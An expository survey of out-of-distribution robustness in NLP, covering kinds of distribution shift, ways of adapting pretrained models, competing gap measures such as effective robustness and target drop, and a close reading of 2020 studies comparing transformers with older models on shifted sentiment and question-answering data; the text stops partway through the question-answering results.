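# Model scale, instruction tuning and out-of-distribution gaps in NLP

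## What out-of-distribution text is and how language models are adapted to a task

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of building software to read, label and write human language. Most of that software now uses language models, which are programs that learn statistical regularities from large amounts of text. Text is in-distribution (ID) for a model when it comes from the same source as the data used to train the model or adapt it to its task. Text from a different source, domain, period or task is out-of-distribution (OOD), and models usually do worse on it. The difference between ID and OOD text is called a distribution shift.

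A company that wants to sort short texts into positive, negative and neutral might train a classifier on product reviews, which are plentiful and have star ratings that can stand in for labels, and then run it on tweets. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, included this pairing in BOSS, a benchmark of five language tasks, each with one in-distribution (ID) dataset and three out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. The reviews come from Amazon and cover 29 product categories. The tweets come from SemEval, a series of shared NLP competitions, and are on average about a third as long as the reviews. To check that the two sources differ, Yuan and colleagues turned each text into a vector (a list of numbers that stands for its meaning), averaged the vectors of each dataset and compared the averages. On a scale where identical datasets score 100, the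 Amazon reviews scored 25 against the tweets and 86 against a second collection of product reviews.

Such a classifier could go wrong on tweets because few of them contain "returned" or "refund", which are strong signs of an unhappy reviewer. Tweets also have irony, hashtags and slang that product reviews do not prepare a model for. The question is whether a bigger model, or one trained to follow instructions, loses less performance in the move from reviews to tweets. The loss can shrink in points or as a share of the original score. It can also appear smaller than it is if the supposedly new text was not new to the model.

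### The models

The simplest classifier, a bag-of-words model, counts the words in a text, ignores their order, and adds up a weight for each word. It learns its weights only from the labelled reviews, so a word that never appears in them contributes nothing when it appears in a tweet.

Word embeddings reduce this problem. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe use a large unlabelled corpus to assign each word a vector, with words that occur in similar contexts close together. A slang word absent from the reviews may then be near a word in the classifier's training data. But each word has only one vector, so "sick" has the same vector whether it describes a patient or a guitar solo. The vectors of a whole text must also be combined, either by averaging them or by using a model such as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes the words in order and updates an internal memory at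 each one, so that "not" can affect how it processes the words that follow.

A transformer computes a vector for each word from the words around it, so it can represent different meanings of "sick" in different sentences. The transformers discussed here first go through pretraining, a general round of training in which they predict hidden or upcoming words across a large corpus, before they are adapted to a particular task. The two main designs are encoders and decoders. An encoder such as BERT processes the whole passage at once, learns by filling in hidden words, and suits classification. A decoder such as GPT uses only the words so far to predict the next one, so it can also generate text. T5, which appears often in this literature, combines an encoder that processes the input with a decoder that generates the answer.

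*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared all of these except the decoders. The transformers it covered were BERT and its relatives, from an earlier generation. BERT Large has about 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. LLaMA-7B, a decoder that Yuan and colleagues tested three years later, has seven billion and was small for its time. "Model size" means the number of parameters. "Scale" also includes the amount of pretraining text and computation, which tend to grow with size and are hard to separate from it.

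### Ways of applying a pretrained model

A pretrained model has learned a good deal about English but not the specific task the company wants it to do. Several methods can adapt it to that task, and they differ in how much of the model they change.

Full fine-tuning continues training on labelled reviews and updates every parameter. For an encoder, this usually means adding a small output layer with one output per label. This specializes the model for the task, but because every parameter can change, it may also alter some of what the model learned in pretraining. Whether that makes the model less accurate on unfamiliar text has to be tested.

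Parameter-efficient tuning also learns from the labelled reviews but keeps most or all of the original parameters fixed. Instead, it trains a small set of parameters, such as thin layers added between the existing ones (adapters) or a compact correction added to the model's large tables of weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA).

Prompting does not change the model's parameters. In zero-shot prompting, the user describes the task, appends the tweet, and takes the model's continuation as the answer. In-context learning adds a few solved examples before the tweet, such as five reviews with their labels. Despite the name, the model retains nothing from these examples once they are removed from the prompt.

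Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning that changes a model's parameters by training it on many tasks phrased as instructions, with the aim that it will follow instructions it has not seen. A developer typically does this once and users then prompt the resulting model, so instruction tuning and prompting are usually used together. Commercial chat models have generally also been trained on human preferences, so comparing one with a raw model seldom isolates the effect of instruction tuning.

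Yuan and colleagues compared several of these methods. They fully fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter T5 on the ID data, and also tuned it on only a handful of examples. They gave zero-shot prompts to the same T5, T0 (a T5 tuned on many prompted tasks), LLaMA-7B and two OpenAI models. For LLaMA and the OpenAI models, they also tried in-context examples from the ID dataset and, where the data allowed, from the training portion of the OOD dataset. In the running example, the ID examples are Amazon reviews and the OOD examples are tweets, so using the OOD examples removes the mismatch between the prompt and the test data.

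What counts as a domain shift depends on how the model is adapted to the task. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) says that a fine-tuned model faces a domain shift when the test text differs from its labelled training data, and a few-shot prompted model faces one when the test text differs from the examples in its prompt. In that design, tens of thousands of reviews tie the fine-tuned model to its source domain, while only a handful tie the few-shot model to it. A zero-shot prompt contains no reviews, so it is not obvious what the tweets have shifted from.

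### Kinds of shift

Moving from reviews to tweets is a domain shift. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Ramponi and Plank, 2020) gives the standard formal account, in which X is the input text and Y is the label. A domain is a space of possible inputs with a probability distribution over them, P(X). A task is a set of labels with the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X). In the textbook case, called covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Tweets look different from reviews, but a given sentence would get the same label in either place. A model that had truly learned the task from reviews could then, in principle, label tweets correctly.

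Real domains are not always so obliging. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers, offer the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software and a compliment to mascara. Here P(Y|X) itself has changed, and no amount of skill with software reviews will supply the right answer unless the model can tell what the text is about. One remedy is to add that information to the input. A prompt that begins by saying "this is a review of a mascara" does so at no cost, whereas a classifier fine-tuned on bare sentences has nowhere to put it. (Hupkes and colleagues call this change "label shift". Ramponi and Plank use the same term for a change in P(Y), the overall mix of labels, so the phrase needs care.)

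"Domain" is a loose term. It can refer to topic, style, genre or level of formality, and in practice it often means whatever a dataset contains. Ramponi and Plank ask whether Twitter is one domain or a collection of them. They also note that the field has long treated the Penn Treebank, a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text, as the typical example of newswire, although it includes reviews and some prose.

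This looseness limits what a study can claim. Hendrycks and colleagues treated two sets of movie reviews as an OOD pair, SST (short, pithy remarks by expert reviewers) and IMDb (full-length reviews by ordinary viewers), training on each and testing on the other. Yuan and colleagues chose not to include both in their benchmark because the two scored 85 on their similarity scale, about as close as the two collections of product reviews. Both choices are defensible, since the movie sets are similar by that measure but differ in length and authorship, a change a company might well face. But "OOD" may mean a shift from clothing reviews to shoe reviews in one paper and from Wikipedia to legal contracts in another, so their results are not interchangeable.

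A time shift occurs when a model is trained on text from one period and applied to text from another. Names, events and slang change even on the same website. A user population shift occurs when the training text and the new text come from different groups of people. Hupkes and colleagues cite work on models trained on one demographic group's language and applied to another's, and give Standard American and African-American English as an example.

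Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, study both in a setting closer to present use. They take the English prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024, and divide them by period, by user group (how early a user appeared and how often that user wrote) and by place, including California, Paris and Tokyo. They then tune a model on one slice and test it on prompts from another. A shift of population usually brings a shift of domain, since users in Tokyo, for example, may ask about different subjects in a different style.

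A change of task is the most drastic kind of shift. The same sentence can be labeled negative for sentiment and positive for toxicity. A classifier with three fixed outputs cannot perform a new task without more training. Instruction tuning is meant to help models handle such shifts, and researchers usually test it by tuning a model on one set of tasks and evaluating it on another.

All the shifts so far can be natural, meaning they lie between real bodies of text. In much of the robustness literature, researchers instead edit or construct test examples. They insert misleading phrases, introduce typos, or write sentences that defeat a shortcut they suspect a model of using. Adversarial examples are the extreme case, chosen because a model fails on them. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out, arguing that they are often remote from real-world performance. Calderon and colleagues regard constructed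 tests as useful for diagnosis but not as a picture of how models perform in practice. That seems right for the company with the tweets, because an adversarial test can reveal a weakness without measuring how often customers will run into it. BOSS, however, includes adversarial datasets alongside its tweets and movie reviews, so an average over the whole benchmark mixes natural and adversarial tests.

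### Two training distributions

A bag-of-words classifier is trained on one body of text, which anyone can inspect, while a pretrained model is trained on at least two. Hupkes and colleagues therefore distinguish three distributions: the pretraining data, the data used to train or fine-tune for the task, and the test data. The test data may differ from the task data or from the pretraining data, and these are different claims. When someone fine-tunes BERT on Amazon reviews, tweets are out-of-distribution relative to the task data, whatever text BERT was pretrained on.

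A large model can also be prompted without fine-tuning. Such a model has been trained on much of the public web, probably including product reviews, tweets, and arguments about whether particular tweets were sarcastic. Relative to its pretraining data, tweets may not be OOD at all, and outsiders often cannot check because developers do not publish the data. Yuan and colleagues concede that it is ambiguous which of their datasets are OOD for such models. The only shift they can be sure of is time, meaning text released after the training cutoff, the date at which the pretraining data ends. Even the test examples and their labels may have been in the pretraining data, a problem known as contamination. Instruction tuning adds more training text, and Seegmiller and Preum define their shifts relative to that text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the uncertainty by training a model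 from scratch on simple synthetic stories without typos and then introducing typos, which the model could not have seen before. This makes the shift certain, but the model is a toy and the shift is artificial. When a large model that people actually use scores well on tweets, it may be generalizing from other kinds of text, or it may already have been trained on tweets.

Some studies compare different architectures, or different sizes of one architecture, on the same shifted test sets, and some pretrain a series of models that differ only in size or data. Others test instruction-tuned models on tasks and domains left out of their tuning, or track a model's OOD scores during fine-tuning. The remaining studies focus on the pretraining data, either by testing models on text written after the cutoff or by searching the corpus for the test examples.

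## Ways to measure the gap, and how they can disagree

Suppose the company with the Amazon reviews trains a small classifier and a large one on them. In this invented example, the small model correctly labels 80% of unseen reviews and 70% of tweets, and the large model 95% and 90%. The large model is the better choice for tweets, but whether its performance also drops less from reviews to tweets depends on how we calculate the drop.

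The absolute gap is the ID score minus the OOD score. The relative drop is that gap divided by the ID score. The error ratio is the OOD error rate divided by the ID error rate. The logit difference is the logit of the ID score minus the logit of the OOD score, where the logit of a proportion p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For example, a model that is right four times for every mistake has odds of 4.

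| Measure | Formula | Small model (80 ID, 70 OOD) | Large model (95 ID, 90 OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | ID − OOD | 10 points | 5 points |
| Relative drop | (ID − OOD) / ID | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Error ratio | (100 − OOD) / (100 − ID) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Logit difference | logit(ID) − logit(OOD) | 0.54 | 0.75 |

The large model looks more robust on the first two measures and less robust on the last two. Suppose the small model makes 200 mistakes on a thousand reviews and 300 on a thousand tweets, while the large model makes 50 and 100. Moving to tweets adds fewer mistakes for the large model (50, against 100 for the small one) but increases its mistakes by a larger proportion (100%, against 50%). The same result can therefore look like progress or decline if a paper reports only one of these comparisons.

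Absolute gaps tend to shrink as scores approach 100 because there are fewer points left to lose through added mistakes. A model that scored 99 on reviews and made twice as many mistakes on tweets would have a gap of one point. Dividing by the ID score hardly corrects for this, since 80 and 95 are similar divisors. The relative drop also counts points that a model could get by guessing. If the task had two equally common labels, random guessing would score about 50. The small model's score above that level falls from 30 points to 20, a loss of a third rather than an eighth.

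The error ratio, however, is unreliable when a model makes few mistakes, because a few wrong labels in the test set can then change the result. Suppose the task has two labels, the reviews are all labeled correctly, and one tweet in twenty is mislabeled at random. The small model's true accuracy on tweets is then about 72% and the large model's about 94%. The corrected error ratios are 1.4 and 1.1, so the large model now looks better on this measure too.

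The error ratio and the logit difference also depend on the score being a percentage of correct answers. Much NLP work reports F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. 100 minus F1 is not an error rate, although researchers often treat it as one.

### Effective robustness

All four measures compare a model's two scores, but none shows whether the model does better on tweets than expected from its score on reviews. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied this question for image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test, but it drops 14 points while the first drops 5. Taori and colleagues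 would call the first model more robust, because a higher standard score usually brings a higher shifted score, so comparing shifted scores alone mixes general skill with robustness.

Their solution, effective robustness, starts with a scatter plot in which each dot is a model, with its ID score on the horizontal axis and its OOD score on the vertical axis. A model with equal scores would sit on the diagonal, but nearly all models sit below it.

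The next step is to rescale both axes by the logit, because a straight line fitted to raw percentages can predict scores below 0 or above 100. For example, a line through the raw scores of the two invented classifiers would predict a score below zero on tweets for a model that scores 25% on reviews. A line through their logits would predict about 21%.

The researcher then fits a straight line to a set of baseline models. Taori and colleagues used 78 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without any technique meant to improve robustness. The line gives an expected OOD score for every ID score. Writing β for that expectation, converted back into percent:

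effective robustness = OOD score − β(ID score)

On the plot, this is the vertical distance from the model to the line.

Suppose the baseline line passes through both invented classifiers, and a third classifier scores 90% on reviews. The line predicts that it will score 82.5% on tweets. If it scores 86%, its effective robustness is 3.5 points. The small and large models both have an effective robustness of zero, even though the large one scores 20 points higher on tweets, because the line predicts that entire gain from its higher score on reviews.

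The slope of this line, in logit units, is about 0.87. When the slope is below one, the logit difference widens as models improve, as it did between the small model and the large one. So a pair of models can show a halved absolute gap, a larger logit difference and no change in effective robustness.

A technique can raise effective robustness while making a model worse, by lowering its ID score more than its OOD score. Taori and colleagues therefore also report "relative robustness" (unrelated to the relative drop), which is the treated model's OOD score minus the untreated model's. On a test built from video frames, image models trained on pictures altered to cause errors averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But those built on ResNet-50, a common image network, scored on average 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than the same network without this training.

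The result also depends on which models define the baseline. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, brought the method to language, with over 350 models that answer questions about a passage. Their ID dataset was SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia passages, and their OOD score was the average over 15 other question-answering datasets. They fitted the line to fully fine-tuned models, so those models average about zero by construction. A positive value means that a model beats fully fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score, and such a model may still lose a great deal outside SQuAD. (Differences in pretraining data complicate the comparison further.)

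### How far to trust the line

Effective robustness is useful only if the baseline models fall near a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 image models. They trained models on one source of images, scored each on a test set from that source and another from elsewhere, and plotted the two scores against each other. They rescaled the scores with the probit, a function similar to the logit.

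On several shifts the fit was almost perfect. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, and tested on newer collections made the same way, the line accounted for over 99% of the variation in OOD scores. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image, fell on the same line as modern networks. Earlier theory had only set limits, usually very loose, on how far the two scores could differ.

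Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why this might happen. In the model, the examples of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. A shift moves the clouds closer together or widens each one, which makes them harder to separate, and also pushes them in a random direction. With enough dimensions, a random direction is almost unrelated to the features that any given classifier relies on, so the push hardly matters and every classifier loses accuracy in the same predictable way. If the distance between the clouds changes by a factor α and their width by a factor γ, the slope of the line is α/γ.

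This argument fails if the direction of the shift is not random with respect to the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose the direction that lowers its accuracy most. Pretraining data may instead contain information about the shift, which can lift a model above the line. This may apply to any language model whose pretraining data included tweets. In the image experiments, models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the ordinary line for CIFAR-10 and satellite photographs, but followed a different line for wildlife photographs.

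Under some shifts, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy had no usable linear relationship. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that did not supply training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. A vertical distance read off a line fitted to these results would mostly reflect scatter.

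OOD scores can also fall as ID scores rise. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) revisited Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, using ten copies of one network, pretrained from different random starting points. They retrained the last layer of each copy many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every copy, the retrained models with higher ID scores tended to have lower OOD scores. The pattern became clearer when they added a method that pushes models to rely on different features.

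Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this trade-off because of the models they chose. When Teney's team kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten copies together, the plot showed a vertical band instead of downward slopes. Researchers commonly keep only the models with the best ID scores, which discards the models that could reveal a trade-off.

Teney and colleagues explain the reversal by features that help on one source and mislead on another. In reviews of food and medicine, "sick" usually signals an unhappy customer, but on Twitter it may be praise. The more weight a classifier puts on the word, the better it does on those reviews and the worse on such tweets. Teney and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model, where adding one misleading feature lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error. They argue that more data from the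 same source does not remove the problem, since "sick" would still signal a complaint in a thousand more reviews. That is a reason to doubt that scale alone must close the gap, though pretraining on varied text differs from collecting more reviews.

Their evidence is thinner for language than for images. They found a clear trade-off on WildTime-arXiv, a dataset of scientific papers whose test papers come from a later period. They also point to published results on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), where three benchmarks with severe shifts show the inverse pattern. The same researchers had used milder shifts in question answering, and there the correlation was positive. Awadalla and colleagues also found that many question-answering models follow a consistent upward trend. The line looks like a fair working assumption for natural shifts of moderate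 size, but WildTime-arXiv is a natural shift too, so each new pair of datasets needs its own check.

Later work has narrowed down when the line bends or reverses. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped curve instead of a line when a misleading feature links the groups in the data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) uses handwritten digits whose colours hint at the label, but less strongly in the OOD test. Higher ID accuracy went with higher OOD accuracy when the labels were clean. The correlation turned negative only when many training labels were wrong and the models trained long enough to fit them.

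Popular benchmarks may also be too easy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many of them leave out the kind of shift in which a shortcut becomes harmful, so a linear relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy is no evidence that models avoid shortcuts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that a positive correlation often results from pooling very different OOD examples. They used a search method to find subsets on which the correlation does not hold. A search for failures will tend to find some, so finding these subsets does not show how often users would encounter them. But they report that the subsets are coherent in meaning, which makes them harder to dismiss as flukes. In the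 running example, classifiers that are more accurate on reviews could also be more accurate on tweets overall but less accurate on sarcastic ones.

### Source drop and target drop

Tweets may be harder to label than reviews, so even a classifier trained only on tweets might not reach 80%. The measures so far don't account for this, because they all use the score on reviews as the standard for the score on tweets.

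Calderon and colleagues separate the two explanations with three scores. SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain. ST is the score of that same model on the target domain. TT is the score of a model of the same kind that has been through training on the target domain and then takes the target test. From these they define two losses:

source drop: SD = SS − ST

target drop: TD = TT − ST

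The source drop is the absolute gap under another name. The target drop is what the model loses by having trained in the wrong place. Subtracting one from the other gives an identity:

SD = TD + (SS − TT)

The last term is the difference between the two in-domain scores. It mostly reflects how much harder one domain is than the other and does not measure the effect of moving a model between them.

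In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on each of two other domains, B and C, so its source drop is 15 points on each. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, so the target drop there is 5 points, and the other 10 come from B being harder than A. A model trained on C scores only 70 on C, so the target drop there is −5. The model trained on A does better on C than the model trained on C itself, which can happen if, for instance, A's training data is cleaner or more varied. C's difficulty accounts for 20 points, more than the whole source drop. Someone who saw only the source drops would conclude that the model handles B and C equally badly.

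The opposite mistake is also possible. When a model moves from a hard domain to an easy one, its score can rise even though it does much worse than a model trained on the easy domain would. In another of their invented cases, a model trained on C scores 70 on C and 80 on A. It appears to gain 10 points from the move, but a model trained on A would score 90 there.

If researchers train and test on every domain in turn, the average source drop equals the average target drop, because each domain serves as source and target equally often. Across all six moves between A, B and C in the full example, both averages are 2.5 points. But the three moves to a harder domain have an average source drop of 15 points and an average target drop of less than 2. Researchers who pick difficult test sets and report only the source drop therefore tend to overstate how much the change of domain hurts performance.

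Calderon and colleagues also prove that the target drop varies less across domain pairs than the source drop does whenever ST follows TT more closely than it follows SS, meaning that a model's cross-domain score depends more on the target domain than on the source domain. Their experiments mostly fit that condition. The proof assumes that source and target are drawn independently from the same pool of domains, but deliberately hard tests are not chosen that way.

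Under these definitions, the target drop is always zero for zero-shot prompting, because there is no source domain and ST and TT are therefore the same number. If a zero-shot model scores 95 on reviews and 90 on tweets, the 5-point difference shows only that tweets are harder for it. Anyone who calls that a robustness gap and compares it with a fine-tuned classifier's gap is comparing two different quantities.

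### Which measure fits which question

A company choosing a classifier for tweets needs only the scores on tweets. If it were choosing between the two image models in Taori and colleagues' example, it should take the one with 76%, however far that model's score has fallen.

The absolute gap is useful for estimating how many more mistakes a model will make on new data. The large invented model will make about 50 more mistakes per thousand tweets than per thousand reviews. Its error ratio is two, so a team that corrects the mistakes by hand will need to be twice as big for the same volume of text. The relative drop is useful for averaging over tasks whose scores sit at different levels, provided that a score of zero really means no skill.

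Effective robustness can show whether scale improves robustness beyond raising all scores together, as long as there are enough baseline models to fit a line and they fall near it. With only two or three models, the logit difference is a rough substitute. It partly accounts for the ceiling at 100, but a change in it may only reflect the slope of the baseline line, which has not been fitted.

The target drop can help a company decide whether to pay people to label tweets. Suppose training on labeled tweets would raise the small model's score from 70 to 72 and the large model's from 90 to 94. The labels would add twice as many points to the large model's score, even though its source drop is half the size of the small model's. However, the company would have to label many tweets before it could measure the target drop.

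## Early head-to-head tests of pretrained transformers and older models

In 2020, two teams based largely at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether pretrained transformers lose fewer points on unfamiliar text than older models. Hendrycks and colleagues compared thirteen models on several language tasks. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested more than 100 question-answering systems on four new test sets. Transformers usually lost fewer points in both studies. It is less clear that they lost fewer than expected given their higher in-distribution scores, or that the transformer design was the reason.

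### Thirteen models on seven datasets

Hendrycks and colleagues built their OOD tests from seven existing datasets. They paired the SST and IMDb movie reviews, and divided Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by product category, and ReCoRD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about news articles, by publisher (CNN or the Daily Mail). They took telephone calls, face-to-face conversations and letters from MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. In STS-B, the task is to judge how close two sentences are in meaning, and the sentences come from headlines, other news text, image captions and video captions.

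The simplest model was a bag of words. Six more used word2vec or GloVe vectors, combined by averaging, by an LSTM or by a convolutional network (ConvNet), which detects short patterns of neighbouring words. The older system for reading comprehension was DocQA, which is built on GloVe. The five transformers were BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with more pretraining text), ALBERT (a version whose layers share weights) and DistilBERT (a smaller network trained to imitate BERT). The team also tested a separate ability, detecting that a text is unfamiliar.

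The most striking results came from STS-B, where the score is the correlation between a model's similarity ratings and people's, multiplied by 100. After training on image captions, the word2vec LSTM scored 75.7 on image captions and 38.3 on video captions, while RoBERTa scored 94.2 and 94.3. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the LSTM's decline as "over 35%", but that figure is in points, and the relative drop is 49%.

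Transformers' scores could also drop sharply. When the models were trained on headlines and tested on other news text, RoBERTa fell from 91.3 to 75.5 and BERT Base from 87.0 to 69.9. The bag-of-words model lost slightly fewer points than BERT Base (16.7 against 17.1), but it started much lower, so its fall from 26.8 to 10.1 was a relative drop of 62%, compared with 20% for BERT Base.

The movie reviews allow a fuller comparison because ten of the models were tested in both directions. The last column of the table shows each model's average loss across the two.

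| Model | Trained on SST: SST score | IMDb score | Trained on IMDb: IMDb score | SST score | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 7.2 |
| word2vec average | 81.4 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 68.5 | 10.7 |
| word2vec LSTM | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 | 17.9 |
| word2vec ConvNet | 85.3 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 6.2 |
| GloVe average | 80.3 | 74.5 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 5.9 |
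| GloVe LSTM | 87.4 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.9 | 8.4 |
| GloVe ConvNet | 84.8 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 80.0 | 7.4 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 4.3 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 4.8 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 3.1 |

When models trained on SST were tested on IMDb, the GloVe ConvNet scored 10.0 points below the 91.0 it reaches when trained on IMDb. The same gap, called the target drop, was 4.3 points for BERT Base. Measured from their SST scores instead, the ConvNet lost 3.8 points and BERT Base lost 4.4, which makes the ConvNet look more robust because IMDb is an easier test for it. The difference in difficulty has the opposite effect when models move from IMDb to SST, where some of the older models have smaller target drops than BERT. Averaging the two directions cancels out the difference in difficulty, and on that average every transformer lost less than every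 older model.

The right-hand half of the table also has the study's best evidence that the transformers' advantage went beyond in-distribution accuracy. Three of the older models scored about 91 on IMDb, almost level with BERT Base at 91.8, but they scored only 79.9 to 83.0 on SST, where BERT Base scored 87.6. BERT Base's slightly higher in-distribution score on IMDb cannot explain much of the difference on SST.

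On the news questions, most of the pretrained transformers' apparent advantage in robustness disappears when each model is compared with a version trained on the target newspaper. Going from CNN to the Daily Mail, DocQA fell from 39.0 to 29.7 and BERT Base from 53.2 to 46.7, while RoBERTa rose slightly from 71.5 to 72.2. But DocQA scores only 30.8 on the Daily Mail even when it trains on the Daily Mail, so training on CNN instead lowered its score by only 1.1 points. This target drop was also small for BERT Base, at 1.5 points, and RoBERTa, at 0.8. The Daily Mail questions were harder for the weaker models, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suspected a difference in difficulty.

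Other shifts were too mild to separate the models. Over the twelve moves between Yelp cuisines, BERT Base, BERT Large and RoBERTa lost an average of 0.8 to 0.9 points, and the two ConvNets lost 0.7 and 0.9. Only the bag of words and the averaged word vectors did clearly worse, losing between 2.4 and 3.9. (Nearly all the Yelp accuracies are multiples of 0.2, which suggests test sets of about 500 reviews. With so few, a difference of one point could easily be chance.)

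On MNLI, BERT Base scored 81.4% on telephone calls, the genre it was trained on, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Its accuracy was impressively stable, but the published MNLI results cover only transformers, so they cannot show that an LSTM would have done worse. The Amazon results cover only BERT Base, which performed well between men's and women's clothing and poorly between baby clothing and music, roughly as one would expect of any classifier. Even the movie reviews may be an easy test, because Yuan and colleagues found the two sets so similar.

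### Size, distillation and pretraining data

Hendrycks and colleagues also compared the transformers with one another and found that larger BERT and ALBERT models did not have smaller gaps. BERT Large has about three times as many parameters as BERT Base and usually scored higher on both ID and OOD text, but it lost at least as many points as BERT Base in most shifts from ID to OOD text. BERT Large lost 24.7 points in the shift from headlines to other news text, while BERT Base lost 17.1, and BERT Large also had the lower OOD score. These models span a narrow range of sizes compared with those in later studies, which include models many times larger.

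Their second finding was that distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a large one, can reduce robustness. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points from CNN to the Daily Mail, and BERT Base lost 6.6. The target drops are much closer, at 1.9 and 1.5, so this example mostly shows that the Daily Mail questions were harder for DistilBERT. The MNLI results fit the claim a little better, since DistilBERT lost 1.9 points on letters while BERT Base gained 0.9. But on Yelp, DistilBERT's average score rose by half a point when the cuisine changed. The warning to test compressed models on OOD text is sensible, but these results are weak evidence that compression itself reduces robustness.

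The third finding is that RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large on most of the shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues point to its larger and more varied pretraining corpus, but the comparison was not controlled, because RoBERTa's developers also trained it for longer, used larger batches, and dropped one of BERT's two training objectives. Isolating the effect of the data would require pretraining the same model in the same way on two corpora. Even that would not separate the effect of corpus size from that of variety unless the corpora differed in only one of the two.

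Hendrycks and colleagues show that more pretraining text is not enough to make a model more robust. GloVe's vectors come from roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with roughly 3 billion for BERT, yet the models built on GloVe were usually less robust. One likely reason is that GloVe has only one vector per word, however much text it learns from.

### More robust, or more accurate?

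The transformers' smaller gaps may only mean that they are better at the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this explanation, noting that gains in accuracy do not reliably shrink the gap. But thirteen models, not all of which ran on every task, are too few to fit a convincing baseline line. Miller and colleagues had enough systems to do it, and a cleaner shift to do it on. (Some of them went on to write *Accuracy on the Line*.)

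They started from SQuAD, in which crowdworkers write questions about Wikipedia passages and the answer is always a span of the passage. They repeated the original procedure, with the same interface and instructions, on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each new test set has about 8,000 to 10,000 questions. They matched the lengths of the passages, so the sets differed mainly in the source of the text. They tested systems submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard from 2016 onwards, without modifying them.

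On the new Wikipedia questions, the systems scored on average within 1.5 F1 points of their original results, so the new procedure made little difference. F1 here measures the word overlap between a system's answer and the reference answers. The average drop was 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon.

Harder questions could explain some of the drop. To check, the researchers answered about a thousand questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 training examples. Their own scores fell by 0.1 points on the New York Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. They also tried to predict the systems' drops from changes in the types of answer, the sentence structure and the reasoning required. On Reddit, the mix of answer types predicted a drop of 2 or 3 points, much less than the actual drop of 14.

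| System | SQuAD | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (LSTM) | 77.2 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo (pretrained LSTM) | 85.9 | 82.7 | 72.6 | 69.2 |
| BERT Large | 92.7 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| XLNet-123 (a later transformer) | 94.9 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| Delphi (trained on six question-answering datasets) | 94.7 | 93.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| The researchers | 95.1 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |

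BiDAF, which predates BERT, lost 21.0 F1 points on Amazon, while BERT Large lost 11.9 and XLNet-123 lost 9.2. The absolute gap more than halved from BiDAF to XLNet-123. But the error ratio, with 100 minus F1 as a proxy for the error rate, rose from 1.9 for BiDAF to 2.6 for BERT Large and 2.8 for XLNet-123.

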